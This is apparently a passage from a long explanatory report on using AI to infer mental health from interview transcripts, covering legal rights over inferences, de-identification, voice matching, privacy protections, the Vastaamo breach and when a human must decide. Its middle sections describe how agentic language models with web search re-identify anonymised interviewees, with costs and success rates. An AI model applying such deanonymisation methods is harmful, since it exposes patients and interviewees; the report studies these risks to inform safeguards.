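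Wachter and Mittelstadt propose that, before drawing such an inference, an organisation should have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for it, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose, and that the data and methods are accurate and reliable. They also want minimum standards for testing the methods before and after they come into use. People could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

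The employer would probably fail to show relevance and, with today's tools, reliability. A clinician could easily show relevance but would still need evidence that the model works. Putting the burden of proof on the organisation makes sense because Ruth may never find out that anyone has analysed her interview.

The proposed right protects people only from unreasonable inferences. An airline might be able to show that depression is relevant to a pilot's work and that its model is accurate. The right would then not help a pilot who didn't want a program to analyse a casual conversation.

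Challenging the score would also expose more of Ruth's private life. She can't refute it by pointing to the transcript, since she did say that she had left the choir and stopped phoning her sister. She would have to explain her family arrangements or produce a psychiatric assessment, and so tell the employer more than she did in the interview. A check before the model runs would therefore protect her much better than a right to object afterwards.

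## Can interview recordings be kept anonymous and secure?

A researcher who scores Ruth's life story for depression does little harm to her as long as nobody can tell the story is hers. Archives try to ensure this through de-identification, the removal of names and other details that point to a person. Re-identification means finding out whom a de-identified record describes.

Tables of data can also identify people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding that postcode, sex and date of birth together single out 87% of people in the United States. But the person managing a table knows what each column holds and can replace dates of birth with ten-year age bands. In an interview, any sentence might identify the speaker, including one the psychologist needs.

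### How few details are enough

Suppose that a speaker lives in a city of 500,000 people, where 1 resident in 1,000 is a firefighter. Suppose also that 1 in 50 of those firefighters has the age and family that the speaker mentions. Then

500,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/50 = 10

people fit the description. If the speaker also describes an incident that only one of the ten has been through, one person is left. The speaker need not have mentioned a name, a street or an employer, so a program that deletes names might change nothing in the transcript.

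A colleague at the fire station would recognise the firefighter from the story alone. A stranger who notices that the three Kent State papers quote the same person can combine the other details each paper reveals.

### What a voice gives away

A speaker-verification program compares two recordings to determine whether the same person is talking. A stricter setting makes it reject more true matches but accept fewer strangers. *Perceptual implications of automatic anonymization in pathological speech* (2025) defines the equal error rate (EER) as the error rate at the setting where both mistakes are equally common. An EER of 0% means perfect identification and 50% is no better than chance, so a higher EER is better for privacy.

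The program used to match voices to speakers in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026), a competition for software that disguises voices, had an equal error rate (EER) of only 4.6% on ordinary, unprotected speech. Clinical recordings can be harder to match. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2025) measured an EER of 18.5% on rather noisy recordings of Chinese adolescents in *Speaker Anonymisation for Speech-based Suicide Risk Detection*.

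That is still risky when the speaker's words have already narrowed the possibilities to a small group. Suppose somebody has voice samples from all ten firefighters and a program with an EER of 20%. The program would match the recording to the right firefighter four times out of five and, on average, wrongly match it to about two of the other nine.

### What archives remove and whom they let in

DAIC-WOZ, a collection of interviews for research on detecting depression, contains 189 sessions of 7 to 33 minutes. An animated character called Ellie, controlled by a human interviewer in another room, asked the questions. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies silenced identifying utterances in the audio and removed them from the transcripts, according to its documentation, *DAIC-WOZ Depression Database*. Researchers get measurements of the face, such as the position of 68 points and the direction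 of gaze, instead of video. The rest of the audio still contains the participant's voice, which someone could try to match with another recording.

The institute therefore also restricts access. According to its download page, USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *DAIC-WOZ Database*, "consent constraints" allow it to share the data only with academics and other non-profit researchers, who must sign a form. The licence for a later version of the collection, USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Extended DAIC End-User License Agreement*, forbids commercial use and passing any part of the data to a third party. A researcher who pastes one of these transcripts into a commercial chatbot arguably breaks the rule against sharing with third parties. Another collection's licence, USTC-AC's *Release Agreement*, forbids attempts to rebuild faces or voices from the processed data and requires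 researchers to report any accidental identification.

Such licences deter people who have signed them and could lose their careers by breaking them, but not thieves or anyone who finds a copy online.

### Re-identification by language models

In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked professionals about their use of AI. Anthropic had redacted some details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists. A model classified 24 of them as discussing published work, and a model with web search then looked for the publications. Li checked the most confident matches by hand and accepted six. Some were dissertations, which have a single author and so point to one person. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

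Although these interviews were about work, some speakers criticised colleagues, admitted doubts about their own skills or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow. Several interviews became identifiable only after the AI interviewer's follow-up questions drew out more detail. Follow-up questions also improve psychological assessments, so better interviews may be harder to anonymise.

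Li asked Anthropic to withdraw the data, at least temporarily, and to seek consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But in the interviews with the general workforce, the AI interviewer had told participants that what they shared "won't be personally attributed to you". They could easily have taken that as a promise of anonymity.

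Lermen and colleagues ran their own system on 33 of the scientists. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. Neither they nor Li could check their matches against a list of the real speakers.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether models could identify the speakers in interviews based on people whose identities were already known. They chose 822 people who had taken public questions on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. A model then wrote an invented interview for each person, using facts from those pages but describing employers and publications instead of naming them. Wen and Li tested models in 15 different set-ups on these interviews.

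The five best set-ups named 47% to 48% of them correctly. Two of these used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the original developer's safeguards. Even without web search, three open-weight models named 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training. The models' confidence was also a fair guide to their accuracy. In the six strongest set-ups with web search, 89% to 97% of the names given with high confidence were correct, so an attacker could ignore names given with less confidence.

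Most psychiatric patients are less exposed than this. The 822 were people with a public presence, including many journalists, film-makers and company founders. Even among them, models confidently identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, on average across the set-ups. When Wen and Li tried to identify the interviewees in all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, 43 matches (3.4%) held up under repeated checks, but nobody has confirmed them.

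For someone with little about them on the web, 3.4% is probably a better guide to the risk from strangers than 47%. That rate is still high for an archive, since about 48 of the 1,408 life stories in the St. Louis collection would lead to a name. The risk also grows after publication as better models come out. On 143 of the invented interviews, each solved by at least one model, GPT-4.1 Mini from April 2025 named 42% of the speakers and GPT-5.6 Terra from July 2026 named 95%. An archive cannot recall transcripts that people have already downloaded.

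### Personal details in mental-health conversations

A transcript can reveal a great deal about a person even without their name. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* used 240 profiles from a US health survey. One model played each person, and another played a chatbot offering support. GPT-5.4 then read only the conversation and tried to infer 21 facts, such as age, occupation, marital status and mental health conditions.

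On average, it recovered 33% of a profile with its first guesses and 41% with three guesses per fact. Three guesses made some items trivial, such as the distress scale, which had only three levels. All but one of the 240 conversations revealed at least one sensitive fact about mental health. People in serious distress gave away no more than the others, and longer conversations revealed only slightly more.

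The simulated patients and the clients in a collection of real counselling sessions each revealed about nine facts, but the facts differed. A model found evidence of the speaker's sex in 25% of the simulated conversations and 86% of the real ones, and of the speaker's age in 47% and 88%. Details like these can narrow a city down to ten people, so real sessions are probably easier to trace. From the most revealing simulated conversation, GPT-5.4 worked out that the patient was a 43-year-old woman who worked as a medical practitioner, lived with her child and had anxiety and depression. In a small town, those details might be enough to identify a real patient.

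### Where the recording goes afterwards

Identifying the patient is often easy because the original recording is still on file under their name. The transcription company and the company that runs the language model may also hold copies, and each organisation may keep backups. If the clinic deletes its copy, the others remain unless a contract requires their deletion.

In *Therapeutic AI and the Hidden Risks of Over-Disclosure*, Anvari and Wehbe (2025) complain that users of mental-health apps rarely learn how companies store, share or reuse their conversations. A clinic can at least ask its vendors how long they keep the data, whether they train models on the transcripts, and which employees can open a file, for example to fix a fault or investigate misuse.

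Training a model on interview transcripts affects privacy as well as the right to withdraw, because the model may later reproduce parts of a transcript word for word, even after the company has deleted the file. Researchers call this memorisation, and it is especially likely for passages that appear many times in the training data.

In a related attack, called membership inference, someone works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If everyone in the data was a patient at a depression clinic, a person's presence in it reveals a diagnosis. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure* cites earlier work that demonstrated both risks but did not test for them.

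### What each protection stops and costs

| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local open-weight model | An outside company receiving the interview | Theft or misuse inside the clinic | Hardware, and often accuracy |
| Masking names | Recognition by name | Recognition from the story | Very little |
| Removing or changing telling details | Many searches for the speaker | Recognition by people who know the speaker | Missing or false facts |
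| Altering the voice | Most voice matching | Recognition from the story | Clues in pitch and tone |
| Deleting the audio | All voice matching | Recognition from the story | Nobody can check the transcript |
| Differential privacy | Most memorisation of one person's interview | Leaks of the transcript itself | Accuracy, above all in small studies |
| Synthetic transcripts | Publication of real people's words | Leaks through the model that wrote them | Unrealistic evidence |

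**Local models.** Ling and Chorney (2026) tested open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters on DAIC-WOZ in *Large Language Model in Automatic Depression Detection*, an abstract in *European Psychiatry*. The most accurate, a DeepSeek model, was right 67.7% of the time, with a precision of 46.2% and a specificity of 72.9%. These figures imply that about 30% of the speakers counted as depressed, so labelling every speaker as not depressed would have been right about 70% of the time. Ling and Chorney conclude that such models are not yet adequate for screening.

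Larger local models do better. In the PTSD study by Kaliosis and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B came fairly close to GPT-5, though it needs far more expensive hardware than a desktop computer. A hospital that can afford the hardware loses some accuracy but doesn't have to send transcripts to an outside company.

**Redaction.** Wen and Li also tested how well changes to the text protected the 143 speakers. The table gives the average success of 12 model set-ups.

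| Change to the transcript | Characters changed | Speakers named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Names and similar details masked | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| The same, then paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Telling passages removed | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Telling details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

The averages understate the risk, because an attacker will use the best model available. After masking, Kimi K3 alone still named 85.3% of the speakers. Adding false details stopped all the models from naming the speaker in only 44 of the 143 transcripts, partly because some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

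Instructing the models to respect privacy lowered the average to 21.6%, but an attacker would not give that instruction. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld a name after being given the instruction, its searches had already found the right one.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a method that keeps details about the interview's main topic and makes the rest more general. This suits an interview about software better than one about trauma, where the incident that identifies a firefighter may also explain the symptoms. *Anonpsy* (2026) rewrites psychiatric case narratives while trying to preserve their clinical structure. Human raters put the risk of re-identification at 1.54 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.80 for a plain rewrite by a language model. These scores reflect the raters' impressions, and a model with web search might re-identify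 people more easily than they expected.

**Voice alteration.** In a study of 1,223 adolescents, Cui and colleagues trained a model to detect suicide risk from speech. It was 70.2% accurate on the original recordings and 68.0% accurate with the best voice disguise, which made voice matching no better than chance. Accuracy was 69.2% with two disguises combined. The test group had only about 120 people, so these drops in accuracy represent one to three adolescents. Most other disguises reduced accuracy significantly.

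A method of disguising voices that suits the assessment of one condition can remove the evidence needed to assess another. Cui, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data*, tested 14 assessment tasks, covering conditions such as depression, dementia and voice disorders. Transcribing the speech and having a synthetic voice read the text worked for some mental-health tasks, but made the detection of voice disorders almost random. Their system chooses a method for each task, tests it and tries again if necessary. It met their standards for privacy and accuracy on all 14 tasks, while the best method used unchanged across tasks met them on eight.

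Each fixed disguise was tried only once, and the privacy standard was an equal error rate (EER) of only 20%, where a higher rate means better privacy. At that level, the ten firefighters were still in some danger of being identified. The average EER was a more reassuring 34% against a stronger attacker that had trained on disguised speech.

The same system masks sensitive passages using a local model, which found them about as well as the commercial GPT-5-nano did. Clinicians rated this masking lower on crisis-hotline calls than on short speech exercises, possibly because the calls are long and open-ended. Psychological interviews are also long and open-ended, so they may be hard to mask for the same reason.

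**Deleting the audio** is simpler and more thorough, but it is a bad idea until somebody has checked the transcript. If the transcription program missed a negation, the audio may be the only proof of the mistake.

**Differential privacy** limits how much one person's data can affect a result. The training procedure M adds random noise. In the simplest version, for any two sets of interviews D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set S of possible results,

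P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

With ε = 0.1, including Ruth's interview can make any result at most about 11% more likely. With ε = 5, it can make a result up to about 148 times more likely, which protects her very little, so a claim of differential privacy is uninformative without the value of ε. The noise needed to hide one person does little damage to the overall pattern in data from millions of people, but in a study of 500 it may hide much of what the researchers wanted to learn. It also doesn't protect a transcript that someone steals or sends to a cloud provider.

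**Synthetic transcripts** let developers test software without handling real interviews, but the results can be misleading. The simulated patients in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure* revealed how depressed they were in 86% of conversations, compared with 27% in real counselling, so a screening tool would probably perform better on them than in a clinic. Synthetic transcripts are not automatically anonymous either. Wen and Li's invented interviews could be traced to the real people on whom the model had based them. The 2025 review *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* cites work that adds differential privacy to the generation of synthetic text, which should reduce this risk but make the transcripts even less realistic.

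### The Vastaamo breach

According to the court, Aleksanteri Kivimäki broke into the computer system of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, in November 2018 and downloaded its patient database. He later published the data of about 33,000 people, as Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026) reports. Victims received ransom demands that threatened, among other things, to release details of their therapy visits.

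Kivimäki denied the charges, but the first court sentenced him to six years and three months in prison. During the appeal, lawyers for the victims said their clients were still suffering, The Record reports. In February 2026 the Helsinki Court of Appeal raised the sentence to six years and 11 months for offences including aggravated data breach and aggravated extortion.

On July 13, 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, which made the sentence final. Kivimäki had been free since the previous autumn, when the appeal court released him to await its judgment. Police issued a wanted notice, and his lawyer thought he was abroad.

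Victims can receive €1,000 to €2,000 for their suffering, depending on how sensitive their therapy data were (Piiroinen, 2026, *Vastaamo-uhrien korvausten maksimi 2 000 euroon*). The Insurance Court increased the awards of 11 victims in June 2026 (Kaleva, 2026, *Vakuutusoikeus korotti yli kymmenen Vastaamo-uhrin kärsimyskorvauksia*), but neither compensation nor the prison sentence makes the records private again.

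Kivimäki did not need a language model to commit the crime, and he took the records from Vastaamo's own system, so keeping data in-house does not by itself make it safe. Vastaamo could not easily have anonymised the notes it used for treatment, since therapists need to know whose notes they are reading. The most useful defences in such a case are ordinary computer security and storing less data. Automated assessment would make stolen records easier to exploit, because a thief could sort patients by severity score and use a language model to search thousands of transcripts for affairs or crimes.

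### Sharing data or keeping it secret

Keeping interviews secret also harms people, though they are harder to count. If nobody outside a company can examine the interviews behind its depression score, patients may depend on a tool that works no better than always answering "no". Ling and Chorney could test small local models because the institute behind DAIC-WOZ shares its interviews with other researchers. Access to the Kent State data would let outsiders determine whether the models missed more depressed women than men.

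Publishing mental health interviews in full is hard to justify, because speakers can't take their words back and the risk of identification rises with each generation of models. Even people who agreed to publication may not have known how easily a model could identify them.

Sharing recordings under a licence is a reasonable compromise for most research. In the 2026 study by Cui and colleagues, clinicians listened to the altered recordings and gave them more than 4 out of 5 for suitability for sharing with outside researchers under a data-use agreement. The team has since shared the adolescents' recordings with a laboratory in Shanghai under such an agreement.

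Researchers can keep the most sensitive interviews where they are stored and have others send in models to be tested on them. Wen and Li are building such a service for their invented interviews and have not released the transcripts. A clinic could do the same and report only the error rates, after checking that a submitted program cannot copy the text into its results. Outsiders could then learn how often a tool is wrong but not why, because finding the reason usually requires reading the interviews it misjudged. A few independent reviewers would still need to read those interviews, on the clinic's own computers and with a record of every file they open.

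## Which decisions need a human decision-maker, and why?

Even if a clinic stores Ruth's interview securely, it can harm her by how it uses the interview. Suppose a model reads the interview and estimates that she is depressed. The clinic might send her a leaflet about sleep, or a psychiatrist might treat the estimate as a reason to keep her in hospital against her will. Almost everyone would let a program decide to send the leaflet but want a human to decide on the hospital stay. Most of the disputes are about decisions between these two extremes.

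### What makes a decision high-stakes?

A decision is high-stakes if a mistake would seriously harm someone's liberty, health, family, work or legal position. It also matters whether anyone can undo the mistake. A court can return a child to her father after a year, but they will still have lost that year together. People are safer if they can contest a decision. To do that, they need to know that somebody made it and on what grounds, and be able to reach someone who can change it. The decider's power also matters, because an asylum seeker usually has only one government to persuade, while a job applicant rejected by one shop can try another.

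These features don't always go together. Losing a job offer is much less severe than a stay in a locked ward, but it is often harder to contest, because the patient knows what has happened and can ask for a hearing, while the applicant may get only a rejection email with no explanation.

Diaz-Asper, Hauglid and colleagues, in *A Framework for Language Technologies in Behavioral Research and Clinical Applications* (2024), also consider the people who use the tool. They see the least risk when humans are closely involved, users understand the tool's limits and a failure has minor consequences. They see the most risk when users barely understand a fully autonomous system and someone's safety depends on its results.

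### The same score in eight settings

| Decision | What the inference would be for | If it is wrong | Chance to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary treatment | Judging whether illness makes someone a danger to themselves or others | Detention for nothing, or release into danger | Often a hearing, but in the middle of a crisis |
| Suicide-risk triage | Deciding whom to see first | A death, or an unwanted police visit | Very little time |
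| Child custody | Judging whether a parent's condition affects the child | Months or years apart, or a child in danger | A hearing, easier with a good lawyer |
| Criminal proceedings | Predicting reoffending, or assessing a defendant's state of mind | A longer sentence, or a dangerous release | An appeal, often slow |
| Asylum | Explaining gaps in an account of persecution, or casting doubt on it | Return to danger | An appeal, perhaps through an interpreter |
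| Insurance | Setting a premium or refusing to pay for treatment | Unaffordable cover or no care | A complaint, if the person learns of the score |
| Hiring | Sorting applicants by mental condition or personality | A lost job | Usually little, since employers rarely give reasons |
| Self-reflection | Noticing patterns in one's own diary | Needless worry or false reassurance | The person can ignore it |

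Employers already use AI to score interviews. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial tool that most Fortune 100 companies use. The tool rates applicants for the job, a different task from screening them for depression.

American courts use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, though it is not a language model reading an interview. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), points out that COMPAS was never meant to be used on its own but often has been.

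Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Responsible Development and Evaluation of LLMs in Psychotherapy*, mention several research experiments that used language-processing programs to detect suicide risk. Diaz-Asper and colleagues warn that remote monitoring of patients' speech could lead to hospitalisation against their will, though this is a possible future harm, not a reported case.

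The custody, asylum and insurance rows are imagined cases, but they would not differ much from existing plans. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for disputes over unemployment benefits. A tool would read the hearing transcript and the documents, then recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim, and a human referee would review the recommendation and sign the decision. The stated aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Custody and asylum hearings can also produce transcripts that such a tool could read.

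Self-reflection with a chatbot, loosely defined, already seems to be common. The stakes are low as long as the person is reasonably well and the result stays with them. But reading "you seem to be coping" could be dangerous for someone who is thinking of suicide.

### What a false alarm costs

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them have some mental condition. The employer runs a test with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.80.

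| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 75 | 180 | 255 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 720 | 745 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 255 people flagged, 180 (about 71%) don't have the condition. A flag raises the chance that an applicant has it from 10% to 29%, so any particular flag is still probably a mistake.

Whether to act on such flags depends on the action. With 75 people flagged correctly and 180 incorrectly, acting on every flag does more good than harm only if the benefit to each person who has the condition is more than 2.4 (180/75) times the harm to each person who doesn't. An offer of a confidential talk easily meets this threshold. Detaining everyone flagged would mean locking up 180 people who don't have the condition in order to treat 75 who do. Rejecting job applicants harms even the 75 who have the condition, and any benefit goes to the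 employer.

Sending the flags to a qualified person changes the numbers a great deal. Suppose a clinician examines all 255 people, recognises 80% of the real cases, clears 90% of the others and makes mistakes that have nothing to do with the model's. The clinician would then diagnose 78 people, of whom 60 (77%) have the condition. (Whether real reviewers correct a model this well is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

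This clinician never sees the 25 people whom the model missed. This hardly matters if the only worry is unfair rejection, but in suicide-risk triage those 25 may be the people in most danger. Triage therefore needs both a human check on the flags and a way for people without a flag to reach a human.

When many employers use the same model, its mistakes may also lead one after another to reject the same person, whereas a harsh interviewer affects only one company's applicants. If three employers each flagged 20% of healthy applicants independently, fewer than 1% of healthy applicants would be flagged by all three. If the three used the same model and asked similar questions, the figure could be close to 20%.

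### Someone must answer for it

People who want a human decision-maker often want someone to hold to account. A language model can explain a custody recommendation at any length, but it has no professional licence to lose if the recommendation is bad. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Legibility, answerability, and refusal* describes "answerability" from the affected person's side as being able to reach a human with the authority to change an automated outcome, to contest an inference and correct the record, and to have the challenge make a difference.

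However, a human who approves the model's output may have too little control to deserve the blame. *Don't blame me* (2026) discusses overseers whose decision-support system restricts what they can do. The restrictions may prevent accidents, but they also weaken the link between the overseer's actions and the result, and in extreme cases turn the overseer into a scapegoat. The referee in Nevada would be at some risk of this, because someone who has five minutes for a case that used to take three hours probably can't rethink the ruling before signing it.

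Accountability also doesn't always require a human decision-maker. A hospital could accept liability for its triage tool, pay compensation for its errors and appoint a doctor with the power to switch it off. The person affected needs somebody with the authority, time and information to change the outcome, and a human signature alone doesn't provide that.

### What the transcript leaves out

A transcript of Ruth's interview contains no pauses, tears or medical history. Stade and colleagues warned in June 2024 that a fully autonomous system might miss earlier suicidal behaviour or important facts about a patient's life, and that models could not pick up nonverbal behaviour. The warning about nonverbal behaviour is less true of newer models that process sound and video.

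Giving the model more to work with, such as the recording, the medical record and permission to ask follow-up questions, would help, but each addition exposes more of Ruth's private life.

A human who reads only the same transcript is missing the same information. In the study of World Trade Center responders, GPT-5 and trained students read the same text, and GPT-5 predicted the responders' questionnaire scores better. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, cites research in which probation officers who overrode a statistical risk score made the predictions less accurate overall. He also reports that differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and nearly doubled in some places, after the US Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that federal sentencing guidelines no longer bound judges.

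The missing context is therefore a good reason to have a human decision-maker who can talk to Ruth, but not one who only checks her file.

### A chance to reply

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, takes one of his main examples from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance because of an automated background check. Nobody found the mistake until one conscientious official looked into the result. Taylor had information that the program lacked, and she needed a person to hear it.

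Huq nevertheless doubts that her case justifies a general right to a human decision. The people who appeal are not necessarily the ones whom the system has wronged. They may simply have more money or education, and some will lie successfully. Appeals also cost money that could go into testing and improving the system for everyone. And legal rules often fix in advance which facts count, in which case a new fact can't change the result. (Someone driving at 70 in a 50 zone gains nothing by explaining that the road was empty.)

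The point about fixed rules doesn't carry over well to psychological inference, because nobody can list in advance every reason a person might leave a choir. If Ruth stopped phoning her sister because the sister had moved in with her, that changes what the missing calls mean, and Ruth is most likely to know it. Huq's argument for improving the system is stronger. If a model repeatedly misclassifies busy people as depressed, correcting it will help far more people than hearing their appeals one at a time, although Ruth still has to deal with this week's decision.

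Another objection is that Huq was writing about programs with a fixed set of inputs, which can't take in an explanation. A current language model can ask Ruth why she left the choir and revise its estimate when she answers, so a human is no longer needed to listen to her. Ruth may still want a human who can overrule the model if it gets her wrong even after she has explained.

### Is a human judgement owed as respect?

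Susienka argues that some decisions need a human even if an AI would always reach the same conclusions as human experts. If a court sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, that person deserves to have the decision made and delivered by somebody who understands what it means for a human life. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight". It is part of what philosophers call recognition respect, which means taking somebody's standing as a person seriously when deciding how to treat them. Handing such decisions to an AI also harms the people who used to make them, because they stop exercising their own moral judgement.

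Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that a human judge is subject to the same law as the defendant in a way that an AI judge is not, because the human judge could one day be a defendant. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that this "role-reversibility" matters because of the ends it serves, and that a system with AI judges might achieve those ends in another way.

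Huq objects that human decisions are often not very respectful. An official with a long queue may rank someone in minutes, discuss their failings out loud or take a dislike to them. People who are ashamed of needing help may find a program easier to face. Huq also notes that governments make many decisions without giving reasons, and suggests that the wish for a human decision-maker may be little more than an "aesthetic preference" that later generations won't share.

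Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to each make eight choices between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. A system was 27 percentage points more likely to be chosen if a human made the final decision. Cutting the share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejected from 30% to 10% had almost the same effect, at 28.5 points.

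A right to human review after a rejection added 16 points, and this gain was no larger when wrongful rejections were more common. If applicants wanted review only to correct mistakes, they should have wanted it more when mistakes were more common. However, they were not told how well the review worked, and their choices between imaginary employers had no real consequences. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) likewise reports that participants generally preferred human decisions in high-stakes settings, citing accountability and humans' ability to handle complicated situations.

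People who would accept many more errors to have a human decision-maker care about more than aesthetics, although their preference doesn't prove that anyone has a duty to satisfy it.

Susienka's argument is most convincing where the decider already has a duty of care, as a doctor or judge does, and Susienka limits it to cases of this kind. It is less convincing about a recruiter with hundreds of files. (Susienka also lists Huq among the advocates of a right to a human decision, although his article argues against one.)

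Huq tentatively proposes instead a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", based on sound training data and at least ordinary industry standards of performance. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums this up as a right to better decisions, whether by humans or machines. Current interview tools would often fall short of this standard. Huq also excludes decisions that have an ethical component or that lack a good measure of what the machine is supposed to predict. A custody case has both problems, so his position is less favourable to automation than it first appears.

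### True but irrelevant

Even a correct inference may be irrelevant to the decision or not enough to settle it. An accountant with depression may keep perfect books. Post-traumatic stress in an asylum seeker could result from torture in their home country or from an attack during the journey. A mother's depression doesn't establish whether her child is safe with her, so somebody has to look at how she cares for the child.

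A human can ask these further questions. But a human who has seen the score may be unable to forget it, and could give it too much weight while sincerely citing other reasons. If a score is irrelevant, the simplest protection is not to produce it, so irrelevance is a better reason to forbid an inference than to add a human to the process.

Mental illness can be a bad reason to reject an individual applicant even if, as some employers would argue, people who are ill may take more time off on average. This is especially true when most of the model's flags are wrong. Jobs such as airline pilot are harder cases, but a medical examination addresses those better than a model that reads casual conversation.

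*Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) recommends that humans keep the final say in areas such as employment, health care and criminal justice, and that nobody infer sensitive attributes without the person's consent. The consent requirement would give job applicants little protection, since they can rarely refuse without hurting their chances of being hired.

### When AI conducts the job interview

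For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran a field experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm hiring customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly divided 67,056 eligible applications into three groups. About 60% of applicants got an interview with an AI voice agent called Anna, 20% got one with a human recruiter, and 20% could choose between the two.

Anna followed the same guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics such as work experience, career goals and willingness to work shifts. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. After the interview, applicants took a test of language and analytical skills. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test result and decided whether to make an offer.

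| Share of applicants, or relative change | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | – | 18% more than with a human |
| Stayed at least a month | – | 17% more than with a human |
| Reported gender discrimination (survey) | 5.98% | 3.30% |

Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI's interviews to be worse. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. The lower rate of reported discrimination somewhat supports Huq's point that people may find a machine easier to face, though only 14% of those invited completed the survey. However, about 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical problems in 7% of cases.

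When applicants in the Philippines could choose whether a human or an AI interviewed them, 78% took the AI. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment strongly preferred a human, but they were choosing who would decide, not just who would ask the questions. The procedure in the Philippines may also have favoured the AI, because applicants who didn't choose in time got a call from Anna, the AI interviewer, which explained how it worked and then asked them to choose.

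The AI's questions may not have caused all of the improvement. Recruiters who conducted interviews also evaluated them, while those who evaluated Anna's interviews reviewed recordings of interviews they hadn't conducted. Perhaps people judge applicants more generously when they haven't interviewed them.

The experiment did not test whether a human decision-maker is necessary, because humans decided in every group. It also did not test psychological assessment. The recruiters considered applicants' experience, English, salary expectations and risk of leaving soon, and nobody scored them for depression or the Big Five. The experiment could not show how many rejected applicants would have done well.

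Humans were also less involved than "humans decided" suggests. For remote applications, an algorithm scored how much detail people gave when they expressed interest, and the firm screened out those below a threshold before any interview. A core team of 43 recruiters handled 90% of the applications, or about 1,400 each in three months.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cautions that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Jabarian told Chicago Booth, his business school, that voice AI is probably best suited to structured jobs with many applicants. After the study, he accepted an unpaid advisory position at the recruitment firm.

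### When AI scores the interview

The experiment by Avery and colleagues comes closer to automating the judgement itself. They advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. Professional recruiters and the commercial AI tool each scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews. A year later, the researchers looked up applicants' careers on LinkedIn.

The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found a job and how senior it was. Its shortlists contained over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more applicants from underrepresented racial minorities. Unlike the AI's scores, the recruiters' scores varied with the time of day. The recruiters' view of an applicant's first answer also influenced how they scored the rest, while the AI seemed to score each answer more independently.

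This is strong evidence against assuming that a human will judge interviews better. But a score can be twice as predictive as a poor one and still not be very good. If most large companies use this tool, it may also be partly predicting its own recommendations to other employers. And finding a senior job is evidence of a successful career, which is different from sound mental health.

The scores also leave out applicants who gave up, so an employer that looks only at completed interviews won't notice losing them. Having to record answers without an interviewer made applicants 53% less likely to continue than applicants who faced no interview. A live online interview made them only 20% less likely to continue. Recorded interviews put off many of the best-qualified applicants, and women were less likely than men to complete them.

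### Forbid, advise or automate

| Position | What it allows | Best reason for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid the inference in some settings | Use elsewhere, such as in a clinic | Nobody can misuse a score that doesn't exist | It also rules out helpful uses in those settings |
| Allow it as one input | A qualified person decides, with the score as evidence | Someone can ask questions and take responsibility | Qualified people are scarce and busy |
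| Automate where this proves better than the available human | The model's result takes effect without case-by-case approval | Some people have no human assessor at all | "Better" may mean better at the wrong thing |

A ban suits settings where the decision-maker has great power and little legitimate need to know. A recruiter could still privately guess that Ruth feels low, but there would be no score on file.

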